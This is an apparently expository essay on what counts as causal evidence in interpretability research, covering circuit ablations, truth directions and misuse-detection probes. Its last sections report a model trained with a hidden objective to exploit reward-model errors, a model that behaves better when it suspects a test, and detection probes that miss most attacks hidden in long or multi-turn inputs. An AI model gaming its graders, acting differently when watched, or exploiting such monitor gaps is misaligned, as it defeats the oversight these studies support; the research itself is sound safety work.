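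An earlier study had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this network and a similar one, and none fully recovered the correct circuit. The methods replaced values in the network with values from other inputs, or approximated doing so, but the study had defined the correct circuit by setting connections to zero. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

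There is no single correct circuit for a set of prompts. A researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all should replace the ablated activations with zeros. If she wants to know how it chooses between the names, averages over similar sentences are better. Either choice is legitimate, but a score such as 87% has no clear meaning unless readers know which one was used. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method, so readers can't rank circuits from different papers by their scores alone.

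### Several explanations that fit

Even if a researcher has settled all of these choices and her circuit passes, another circuit might have passed too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions of a few binary inputs, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They tested two approaches, finding a circuit and then interpreting it, or starting with an algorithm and looking for where the network carries it out. Neither gave a unique answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms passed the test for causal abstraction on one network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of it.

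It is easy to construct such a case. Suppose a network should answer yes if exactly one of its inputs, p and q, is 1. It has four hidden units:

- h1 is 1 if only p is 1
- h2 is 1 if only q is 1
- h3 is 1 if at least one of them is 1
- h4 is 1 if both are 1

The network answers yes if h1 + h2 + h3 − h4 is above 0.5. The sum is 2 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If we set h3 and h4 to zero, the sum is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so every answer stays correct. The same is true if we set h1 and h2 to zero instead. We can therefore report either of two perfectly faithful circuits that describe different algorithms. One checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is, and the other checks whether at least one input is 1 but not both.

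A single unit can also have more than one interpretation. A unit that is on only when two earlier units are both on computes "and" if "on" means true, and "or" if "on" means false. Both descriptions predict the same result for every intervention, so it hardly matters which one a researcher picks. The two circuits, however, predict different results if someone damages h1, so the choice between them matters. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would reveal the spare pair, because removing h1 and h2 disables the first circuit but not the network.

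The evidence from Méloux and colleagues is strong for the networks they studied, because they checked every candidate. It is unclear whether large models allow more alternatives or fewer. A large model has more parts that could fit an explanation, but its behaviour is also richer, so an explanation must account for more. Nobody can list all the candidates for a large model, so a researcher who finds one good circuit usually doesn't know how many others would do as well.

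### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Testing for causal abstraction requires a map from the network's activations to the variables of a simpler algorithm. DAS uses a rotation for this, but the definition allows any function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions, so passing the test is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

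A small network shows how this can happen. Its hidden layer stores the inputs p and q unchanged, and the network answers yes if p + q is above 1.5, so only when both are 1. A strange algorithm could do the same task differently. It first computes s, which is 1 if p and q differ and 0 if they match. It then answers yes if s = 0 and q = 1.

To show that the network "contains" s, we use a map that turns (p, q) into (s, q). It loses no information, because s and q together determine p. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), for which s = 1, and the source input is (1, 1), for which s = 0. Swapping s gives s = 0 and q = 1, so the algorithm predicts yes. This translates back to the activation (1, 1), and the network does output yes. The same works for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. But it is the map that compares p with q, which the network never does.

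Swapping along a single direction can't do this. For the base input (0, 1), the algorithm requires sources (0, 0) and (1, 1) to change the answer to yes. The sum starts at 1, so each swap must raise it by more than 0.5. With a single direction, the change from source (1, 0) equals those two changes added together, so it would raise the sum by more than 1 and also give yes. But the algorithm predicts no, because s is 1 for that source. A test restricted to one direction therefore correctly rejects the strange algorithm.

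Most researchers use linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. This prevents the map from doing the kind of computation it did in the example, but the restriction is justified only as far as the hypothesis holds. If a network stores a variable in a curved or other non-linear form, a linear map will miss it, as may have happened with the carried digit in addition. More flexible maps may find such variables, or they may fit variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better fit. The non-linear version of DAS from the 2025 competition has this problem.

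Linearity isn't enough either, because the dormant path in GPT-2 came from a one-dimensional linear map. The critics and defenders of DAS recommend further restrictions that work well together. Wu and colleagues want the map trained on many examples and tested on new ones, which rules out directions that only copy one answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer to search in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers have written at a position passes through it. An earlier component therefore can't send the real signal around the patch, as it can with an MLP. It also helps to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights, much as Hewitt and Liang fitted probes to random labels. If the map does equally well there, its success is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

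### Removing transistors from a known machine

Researchers usually can't check these methods against a complete account of a complex system, because no such account exists. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level. In one experiment, they removed single transistors from a simulation of the chip and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. Some of these removals prevented only one of the games from starting.

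No transistor in the chip is specific to Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist who found the same result in a brain might announce that she had discovered the part responsible for the game. Each transistor does a small part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, and the games depend on these operations in different ways. The removals were precise and had real effects, but overall the methods didn't satisfactorily explain how the chip works. *A dynamical perspective*, a paper on how genes regulate one another, compares the situation in its field to this one.

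Removing a transistor is most like setting a component to zero, so the study is weaker evidence against interventions that test for a specific variable. An interchange intervention could show that a group of transistors holds the carried digit in an addition, but someone would first have to suspect that the chip was adding numbers there.

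## What must a claim satisfy to count as a causal explanation?

Subtracting a language model's average activation on false statements from its average on true ones gives a direction that separates the two groups. Marks and Tegmark (2024) studied such directions in *The Geometry of Truth*, using simple statements about cities, translations and numbers. They found that probes trained on one kind of statement also worked on others, and that shifting activations along the direction made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

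Neither a probe's accuracy nor one successful intervention is enough to establish that this direction is how the model represents truth.

### What philosophers ask of a mechanism

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability research should be mechanistic in this sense. In a network, the entities could be attention heads or directions, and the activities could be copying a name or comparing two numbers. The organisation is the order of the steps and which part reads from which.

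By this standard, a direction is at most one entity in a mechanism. A full account would also include the components that compute whether a statement is true and write the result along the direction, and the later components that read it. Wang and colleagues come much closer with their circuit for completing names, because they describe what each group of heads does and where its output goes.

According to the philosopher James Woodward, X causes Y, roughly, if someone could change Y by intervening on X in a way that affects Y only through X. The swap that opened a dormant path failed the last condition, because it changed the output through a unit other than the one that held the feature. Something similar could happen with truth if shifting activations along the direction simply makes the model more likely to write the word "true". To check this, a researcher can instruct the model to write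 "no" after true statements and "yes" after false ones. If the direction carries truth, shifting a false statement's activations towards "true" should make "no" more likely.

Carl Craver adds a test, mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change the behaviour, and triggering the behaviour should change the part. In the toy network that refuses messages, h2 fails the first condition because changing it has no effect on refusals, even though it usually changes when the network goes from answering to refusing. An attention head that adds 10 on every input fails the second condition. Removing it can break the answer, but its output never varies with the task. The truth direction meets both conditions on Marks and Tegmark's statements. So does h1, whether an analyst believes it represents a (the message asks for something dangerous) or b (it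 mentions a weapon), so the test can identify the parts of a mechanism without showing what they represent.

A claim about how a model represents truth belongs to the algorithmic level of David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level describes what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level describes its representations and steps, and the implementation level describes the physical machinery. For a network, the implementation level consists of known weights, multiplications and the hardware that runs them. Knowing every weight therefore doesn't settle a claim about the algorithm, and neither do correct answers, since many algorithms can give the same answers.

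### Four conditions and a false explanation that meets them

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw on this literature to define what counts as a mechanistic explanation of a network. They set four conditions:

- It is model-level, so it explains the network itself and not a larger system that also includes, for example, search tools or a method for choosing among the model's outputs.
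- It is ontic, so it refers to things that are really in the network and not to convenient fictions that help people predict it.
- It is causal-mechanistic, so it follows the process step by step from input to output and leaves no unexplained gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so some possible result would count against it.

The claim about truth meets the first condition. It meets the second if the direction is a variable in the network, which is disputed. It fails the third as it stands, because it leaves out how the model computes truth and what it does with the result. Whether it is falsifiable depends on the wording. "The model has some sense of truth" rules out very little, but "removing this direction will make the model worse at judging statements about cities" could easily be false.

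These conditions describe the right kind of explanation, but a false explanation can meet them all. For example, the claim "Weapon words set h2, and h2 sets the output" is about the toy network itself, names real units, traces the path from input to output and is easy to test, but flipping h2 shows that it is wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also ask for explanatory faithfulness. An explanation must reproduce the network's outputs, and its intermediate values at each layer must match the network's activations. This standard is much stricter, but matching values are still only observational evidence. If a and b agreed in every message, the false explanation would give the right value for h1, h2 and the output every time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the causal structure to match, which rules out the false explanation.

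They argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation, in terms of its learned structures, for a proposed explanation to match. Williams and colleagues reject the idea that there is one true way to divide up a network. Biologists can explain the same process in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and each level has its own mechanisms. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

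The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that the best explanation depends on what people want from it and how precise it has to be. That doesn't make every explanation that fits acceptable. A description in terms of cells and one in terms of organs can both be right if they predict the same results from interventions. But two circuits that predict different results when h1 is damaged can't both be right, whatever their intended use.

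### A rival that passes a causal test

Causal tests can also accept a wrong explanation. A post on the forum LessWrong, *A Small Foundational Puzzle for Causal Theories of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a case that we can restate with the toy network. Suppose a and b are equal in every message, so the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The network computes

h1 = a and y = h1

and the rival explanation says

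h1 = b and y = h1

The rival passes the test for causal abstraction. On the input (0, 0), the network and the rival both give y = 0, and if we force h1 to 1 on that input, both give y = 1. The results also match on (1, 1), although b never affects the output. The error appears only on a new input such as (1, 0), where the network refuses and the rival predicts that it won't. The post argues that the definition in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem.

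One reader replied that an explanation should state which inputs it covers, here those where a = b. The post's author agrees that this would make the predictions correct, but maintains that the rival explanation still misdescribes how the network handles those inputs.

That seems right. In the toy network, a and b arrive through separate connections, so we could cut each one and see that only a matters, even without a new message. In a language model, both would be properties of the same text, with no separate connections to cut, so researchers would usually have to write texts in which the two properties differ. The puzzle is therefore more a reason to test causal abstraction on inputs that separate the likely rival explanations than a refutation of it.

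### What it takes to represent truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three tests for a representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if it passes all of them:

- Information: the activations correlate with the property well enough for a probe to predict it.
- Use: removing this information makes the model worse at a task that depends on the property.
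- Misrepresentation: an intervention can make the model mistake an input without the property for one that has it.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry the relevant information. Marks and Tegmark tested directly for misrepresentation by making models treat false statements as true. This result is less direct evidence that the models use the information. More direct evidence would come from removing the information and finding that the models then judge statements less well.

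A direction could pass all three tests while representing something other than truth, such as whether a city and a country are associated.

| Statement | Is it true? | Do the city and country go together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

If all the test statements are like the top two, a probe that reads the last column predicts truth perfectly. Removing the information in that column would make the model worse at judging those statements, and changing it would make the model call a false statement true. But the probe would be wrong about every statement containing "not".

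Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier methods for reading a model's beliefs from its activations and found that the probes failed on negation, among other cases. They also argue that better data might not be enough, because many properties, such as being widely believed, often coincide with truth on the statements researchers use. Marks and Tegmark improved their directions by training on statements together with their opposites, which breaks the correlation in the table but not necessarily the correlations between truth and other properties.

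*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) trained linear classifiers to detect whether a model's own answers were correct. Classifiers trained on different tasks had little in common and did not transfer from one task to another. This doesn't contradict Marks and Tegmark, because whether a model has answered correctly is a different property from whether a statement it reads is true. But it is further evidence against a single direction that works for every kind of truth.

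Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the part of the system that carries information, from its content, which is what the information is about. "This direction is how the model represents truth" is a claim about both. There is good evidence that the direction affects how models label simple statements, but weaker evidence that its content is truth rather than a close correlate.

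### A working list

We can turn these demands into six requirements for a causal claim about a network. Barez and colleagues propose a framework with similar aims that scores methods on attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability.

| Requirement | Mistake it guards against | Closest part of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| State the quantity claimed | Reporting a probe's accuracy as a causal effect | Defining the model, layer and behaviour at the start |
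| Test necessity and sufficiency | Taking a part with some effect for the whole mechanism | Causal validity, completeness |
| Rule out rivals | Choosing one explanation when others fit as well | Stability, in part |
| Compare with a randomised network | Crediting training with structure that was already there | Baselines |
| Predict new cases | Relying on a correlation that holds only in the test data | Stability under rewording, prediction tests with people |
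| State the assumptions | Hiding the step from result to conclusion | None |

Attribution faithfulness measures whether importance scores agree with the effects of real interventions. It has no separate row because it applies mainly to those scores. Human interpretability is separate, since an explanation can be correct but hard to follow. A useful measure of it, from Barez and colleagues, is whether people predict a model's behaviour better with the explanation than without it.

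Joshi and colleagues borrow the term "estimand" for the quantity that would answer a question if one could compute it exactly. "The model represents truth along this direction" could refer to the accuracy of a probe, the change in the model's answers after a shift along the direction, or the share of the model's normal judgement that passes through the direction. A high value for one of these doesn't guarantee a high value for another. A more exact claim would specify the model, the layer, the kind of statement, the intervention, and how much the probability of answering "true" changes.

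**Necessity and sufficiency.** Barez and colleagues measure these on the same scale:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the part / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the part / normal performance

Here "without" means that researchers replace the part's activations with reference values, and "with only" means that they replace all the other activations instead. Two parts that back each other up can each have a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, so counterfactual methods predictably miss such causes, as *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns.

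The same paper notes that causal dependence in networks doesn't always pass along a chain. Suppose B equals A, and C is on exactly when B is at least 1. Raising A from 1 to 2 changes B, and lowering B from 1 to 0 changes C, but raising A from 1 to 2 doesn't change C. A researcher who tested each link separately could conclude that A influences C through B, even though this never happens if A is always 1 or 2. An explanation without gaps therefore requires testing the whole path as well as each link.

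Steering along the truth direction is sufficient to change the model's answers. According to Joshi and colleagues, this establishes a "control handle", but calling the direction a representation requires more evidence. The direction may combine several concepts or work through a shortcut the model doesn't normally take. The case for a representation would be stronger if steering had the same effect in other settings and little effect on unrelated behaviour.

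Barez and colleagues score the last point by specificity, which is the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed sizes of the effects on all tested behaviours, including the target. Suppose a shift changes truth judgements, the target, by 2, sentiment judgements by 1 and the model's general tendency to agree by 1, all on comparable scales. Its specificity is 2/4 = 0.5. If the researcher had tested only truth and sentiment, it would be 2/3. Adding control behaviours can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so the score means little unless readers know which ones the researcher included.

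A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence can determine it. Méloux and colleagues state the standard condition from statistics that different values of the unknown must lead to different observations. Joshi and colleagues allow for evidence that narrows the possibilities but leaves more than one. They call the hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish an equivalence class. A quantity is identifiable up to that class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in it.

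In the toy network, if a and b agree in every message, "h1 holds a" and "h1 holds b" belong to the same equivalence class. An analyst can still establish the effect of h1 on refusals, because it is the same under both hypotheses, but she can't establish the effect of weapon words on refusals, because it differs between them.

The same reasoning applies to truth. If every test statement is affirmative, no amount of data will separate truth from whether the city and country go together. Adding negated statements separates these two, but it doesn't separate truth from what people commonly believe. That requires false statements that many people accept, and facts that few people know but the model does. Joshi and colleagues give a similar example for a method that recovers concepts from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method finds a mixture of the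 two.

Méloux and colleagues argue that non-identifiability explains why interpretability results often generalise poorly and change with small choices of method. This is plausible, but they call identifiability only a conceptual analogy until researchers express their questions as formal statistical problems. Unstable results can also have simpler causes, such as too little data. Instability is therefore a useful warning sign, but stable results don't remove the need to name rival explanations. Ten training runs may agree on a direction because they all learned the same correlate.

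Comparing a network with randomised ones is a useful control for saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal maps, but Méloux and colleagues call it "a very low bar".

Comparing a trained model with random networks tests some claims about a probe better than others. A random network still distinguishes "Paris" from "Tokyo", but it has not learned which country either city is in. If researchers test a probe on cities left out of its training data, success on the trained model and failure on random networks would be good evidence that training put knowledge about the world into the activations. This result would not be evidence about whether the probe reads truth or the association between city and country, because a random network has learned neither.

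A fully randomised network is a poor control for steering because it produces no sensible outputs for steering to change. Random directions in the trained model, with the same length as the steering vector, are more useful. Directions fitted to scrambled labels are a stricter control, as Eftekharizadeh found with explanations. Researchers should be able to say which alternative explanation their control would have revealed.

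**New cases.** An explanation says more than its data if it predicts what will happen under conditions that nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues propose a score for whether an intervention has the same effect when someone rewords the input:

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect across rewordings / average squared effect)

If the effect is 1 on one wording and 3 on another, the variance is 1 and the average squared effect is 5, so the consistency is 0.8. This check is sensible, but because rewording preserves meaning, a direction that represents "the city and country go together" rather than truth could easily pass it. A more revealing test uses cases where rival explanations disagree, with the prediction written down first. For truth, these cases include negation, statements inside a story, statements that someone in the text wrongly believes, and questions whose answer depends on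 several facts.

An intervention supports a claim only if certain assumptions hold, and Lin and Liu list the usual ones for each method. For patching, the tested parts must account for all the relevant paths, the patch must not activate a dormant path, and the measured output must reflect the behaviour of interest. For sparse autoencoders, the dictionary must contain the model's own features rather than another set that reconstructs the activations equally well. For causal abstraction, the search must find real correspondences rather than artefacts of the optimisation.

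Marks and Tegmark's shift relies on the same assumptions as patching, or similar ones. In particular, the words "true" and "false" in the output must reflect the model's judgement of the statement. Reversing the labels would test that assumption. Comparing the shifted activations with those on real statements would help test for a dormant path.

By these standards, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one. In the models tested, shifting activations along the direction changes how the models label simple factual statements, and the direction transfers between several kinds of statement. It is reasonable to suspect that the models use it for something close to truth. The evidence does not yet show that it is *the* way they represent truth, and the transfer failures make that claim look doubtful for truth in general.

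Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds in their scoring framework lack a theoretical basis, that the full set of tests is resource-intensive, and that results may depend on the task. They describe the framework as a starting point. Even without these limits, combining the scores into a single total would be a mistake, because high stability can't make up for failing to test a rival explanation.

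### Two audits of published claims

In their pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half of the claims allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 63%. The rate was 53% both in abstracts, where there is little room for caution, and in the rest of the papers. About 12% of claims were two rungs too high on Pearl's ladder, typically because a paper reported a probing result with a word like "encodes".

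The coding rules make some of these gaps look worse than they are. They count cautious phrases such as "may encode" the same as "encodes". They also count calling a part "necessary" after an ablation as an overstatement, because Joshi and colleagues reserve necessity for counterfactual claims about particular inputs. Barez and colleagues define necessity by how much performance falls on average after an ablation, so a paper could follow their framework exactly and still count as overreaching in the audit. The disagreement is about words, but it supports the advice to state the quantity.

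Lin and Liu examined whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They chose ten papers from four lines of research, and one person coded them. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a measure such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation as causal support without stating what would justify doing so, and three more did this in part. The other two distinguished such measures from causal support, and both were about how the methods fail.

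Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers and again reported that none had a section on assumptions. This adds very little, because such a section would be in the body of a paper, and the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. The coders also agreed on only 57% of papers when judging how far assumptions were disclosed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that both samples are too limited to show how common the problem is.

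Lin and Liu also code some of the original ten harshly. They record no falsifiability test, for example, in Wang and colleagues' study of name completion. But that study's completeness test, which the circuit failed, checked one of the assumptions Lin and Liu list, even if the paper didn't label it as an assumption.

Lin and Liu's proposal follows from the audit but doesn't depend on its numbers. They want papers to say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and what strategy supports it, and to list the assumptions in the main text. For each core assumption, a paper would test or stress it or say what finding would count against it, and would explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. They took the idea from economics, where researchers routinely argue over such assumptions. They concede that the sections could become a formality, and ask reviewers to look for real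 tests. Testing one doubtful assumption as thoroughly as Wang and colleagues did gives readers more evidence than listing five without testing any.

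## When is a readable signal enough?

Many uses of a readable signal don't depend on a causal claim, so they don't need causal evidence. In the toy network, h2 detects weapon words but has no effect on refusals, so it is enough for flagging those words but not for explaining refusals.

### What each purpose requires

| Purpose | Question | Evidence needed | Is h2 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Does this message have the property? | Error rates on inputs like those in use, at the threshold in use | Yes, for weapon words |
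| Predict | What will the network do with inputs that nobody has tried? | Forecasts made before anyone saw the result | Only while a and b keep their usual correlation |
| Change | Will this edit alter the behaviour and little else? | Interventions, with controls and a check for side effects | No |
| Explain | How does the network produce the behaviour? | Interventions that separate rival explanations | No |
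| Vouch for safety in new conditions | Will the finding still hold there? | Tests in those conditions, or a good reason why the signal and the behaviour can't come apart | No |

A detector can rely on a correlation without a causal link, as long as the correlation holds wherever people use the detector. A barometer helps to forecast storms, but changing its reading doesn't prevent them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a similar case, in which a critic model predicted AI agents' failures well (AUC 0.94), but using it to intervene could make the agents succeed less often.

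Even for detection, a high AUC is not enough, because most traffic is harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it will flag 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. If a company refused every flagged request, over 99% of the requests it refused would be harmless.

### Probes that screen real traffic

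The strongest evidence for readable signals comes from probes that AI companies use to catch misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini.

A probe's main attraction is its low cost. Having a second language model read every conversation may double a company's computing bill. A probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed, and Kramár and colleagues put its cost at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's.

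They trained most of their probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input. Each long prompt in the table has a request hidden in software code and can run to about a million tokens. The last row gives results for a language model instructed to classify the requests. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, several turns | Missed attacks, reworded by a model |
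|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The linear probe works acceptably on short prompts but misses almost every attack in long ones, because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 4 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5, so the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request leaves the average very close to −1.

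Taking the highest score instead of the average would catch the request, but in a very long prompt some harmless token is likely to score high by chance. One such probe missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the rolling-window probe computes a weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and takes the highest of these averages, so that one stray token counts for less. Training an attention probe on long prompts also fixed the problem, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold.

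The rolling-window probe missed a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. Kramár and colleagues accept many misses to keep false alarms rare. When they set the threshold, they count a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

The probe can decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to the language model. With about 8% of requests passed on, this combination made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of sending everything to the language model. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that starting with a probe typically gave the same performance for a half to a third of the cost.

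Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that monitors every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange, and the system combines both scores:

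final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run one large classifier on all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system. This comparison makes the new system look a little better than it should, because their table gives 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for an intermediate version without probes.

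Real traffic can show how often a system refuses but not how many attacks got through, since nobody has labelled them. The company therefore paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, compared with the three or four they would have found at the previous generation's rate. That is encouraging, but with such small numbers the difference could be due to chance. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight test questions.

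The probe also improved the combined system's accuracy. Its mistakes overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's than two text classifiers' mistakes did with each other, so the activations seem to contain evidence that text classifiers tend to miss. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which may mean that it partly detects the topic.

Both teams needed error rates, a comparison with the best alternative and tests on unfamiliar inputs, and they largely provided these. Neither needed to know whether the model uses the direction that its probe reads. People building a detector may also have very few examples of what they want to catch. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that adding many negative examples generally helps when there are one to ten positive ones, and that larger models need fewer positives.

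### Forecasting the rule a model will follow

A probe on live traffic classifies one input at a time. It is more ambitious to forecast how a model will treat a whole class of inputs that nobody has shown it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this with 270 small transformers that judge strings of brackets. Every string in the training data satisfied either both or neither of two rules:

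- Counting: the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- Nesting: the counts are equal and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

All the models learned to classify strings of brackets almost perfectly. The researchers then tested them on strings like "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but doesn't nest them correctly. Some models accepted nearly all of these strings, while others rejected most of them. Eighteen single-layer models used only the first bracket to decide.

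The forecast uses only attention maps from ordinary strings. Li and colleagues call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones by that point. They looked for heads whose attention weights at the end of the string separate violations from other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contain both. They predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

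Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. The forecast missed 32% of the models that did so. When fitted on some models and tested on others, a predictor reached an AUC of 0.95 using the training settings and 0.85 using the attention heads. On models trained with settings it had never seen, it reached only 0.54, close to chance, using the training settings, but 0.73 using the heads.

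To test whether the attention patterns cause the behaviour, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with heads that consistently favoured violations then followed the nesting rule less. But models followed it more if they had a more common type of head, which favours either violations or the other positions depending on how the string ends. An attention pattern associated with the nesting rule can apparently make a model follow it less.

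This reversal depends on how the researchers classify heads. It appears when they classify them by their behaviour on the new strings. When they use behaviour on ordinary strings, as the forecast does, removing the patterns tends to make models follow the nesting rule less, as one would expect if the patterns were a cause. About a quarter of the heads of the more common type behaved differently on the two sets of strings.

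A second experiment separates prediction from causation more clearly. Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model can move either the first auxiliary verb ("doesn't") or the main one ("does") to the front. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was also the main one. In 59 models, at least one early attention head put more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in most training sentences. About 76% of these models moved the main auxiliary in new sentences where the two differed, while the reported figures imply about 40% for the other 20. Ablating the heads changed the average result by less than one percentage point.

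The heads therefore have some predictive value, although always guessing "main auxiliary" would have been right for about two-thirds of the models. The null result doesn't prove that the heads do nothing, since other components may do the same job. Li and colleagues suggest that some predictive patterns are side effects of learning the rule. If so, training produces both the pattern and the behaviour, and a forecaster can use the pattern to predict the behaviour even though it isn't the cause.

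This approach needs many similar models. Li and colleagues could measure how often the pattern and the rule go together because they had trained hundreds of networks on tasks with known rules, but a developer with one frontier model doesn't have a set of networks like this to compare. Li and colleagues also cite a result that favours looking for mechanisms, from Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that features with a causal role predicted a model's errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features without one.

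### Searching for a planted objective

An auditor may not know what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that the researchers had deliberately trained into a language model. The objective was to score well with reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, by exploiting the graders' known errors. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective.

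Three of the four teams found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and it failed. The extra access probably helped, but because the three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, their success doesn't show how much interpretability added to searching the data. Measuring that would require giving some teams only the data and others only the weights.

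A sparse feature can suggest a hypothesis, such as that the model is flattering its graders, which an auditor can then test with new prompts. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, because the signal may not reveal the model's objective.

### Steering a model that recognises tests

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said during safety tests that it was probably being tested. If it behaved well for that reason, the tests would make it look safer than it was. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's 2025 safety report, describes an attempt to measure this effect by steering.

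The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On test scenarios, features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" were much more active in the final version. They collected ten such features and computed four more directions from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activation for "The following is a real scenario" from the activation for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each of the 14 directions while it worked through 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence.

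| Model | Misaligned actions in the 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered away from a test-related direction | Up to 8–9%, mostly 0–5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered along one of ten random features | 0% |
| Sonnet 4, the earlier model, no steering | About 11% |

Without steering, Sonnet 4.5's output expressed suspicion of a test in more than 80% of the scenarios. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made such remarks much less common.

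The random features used as a control caused no misaligned actions in ten sets of 100 scenarios, so chance or general disruption is unlikely to explain the highest figure, even though it is the largest of 14 results. The control is weaker for the directions from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic gave only the sparse features a standard length. The researchers also chose the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect that left the model coherent.

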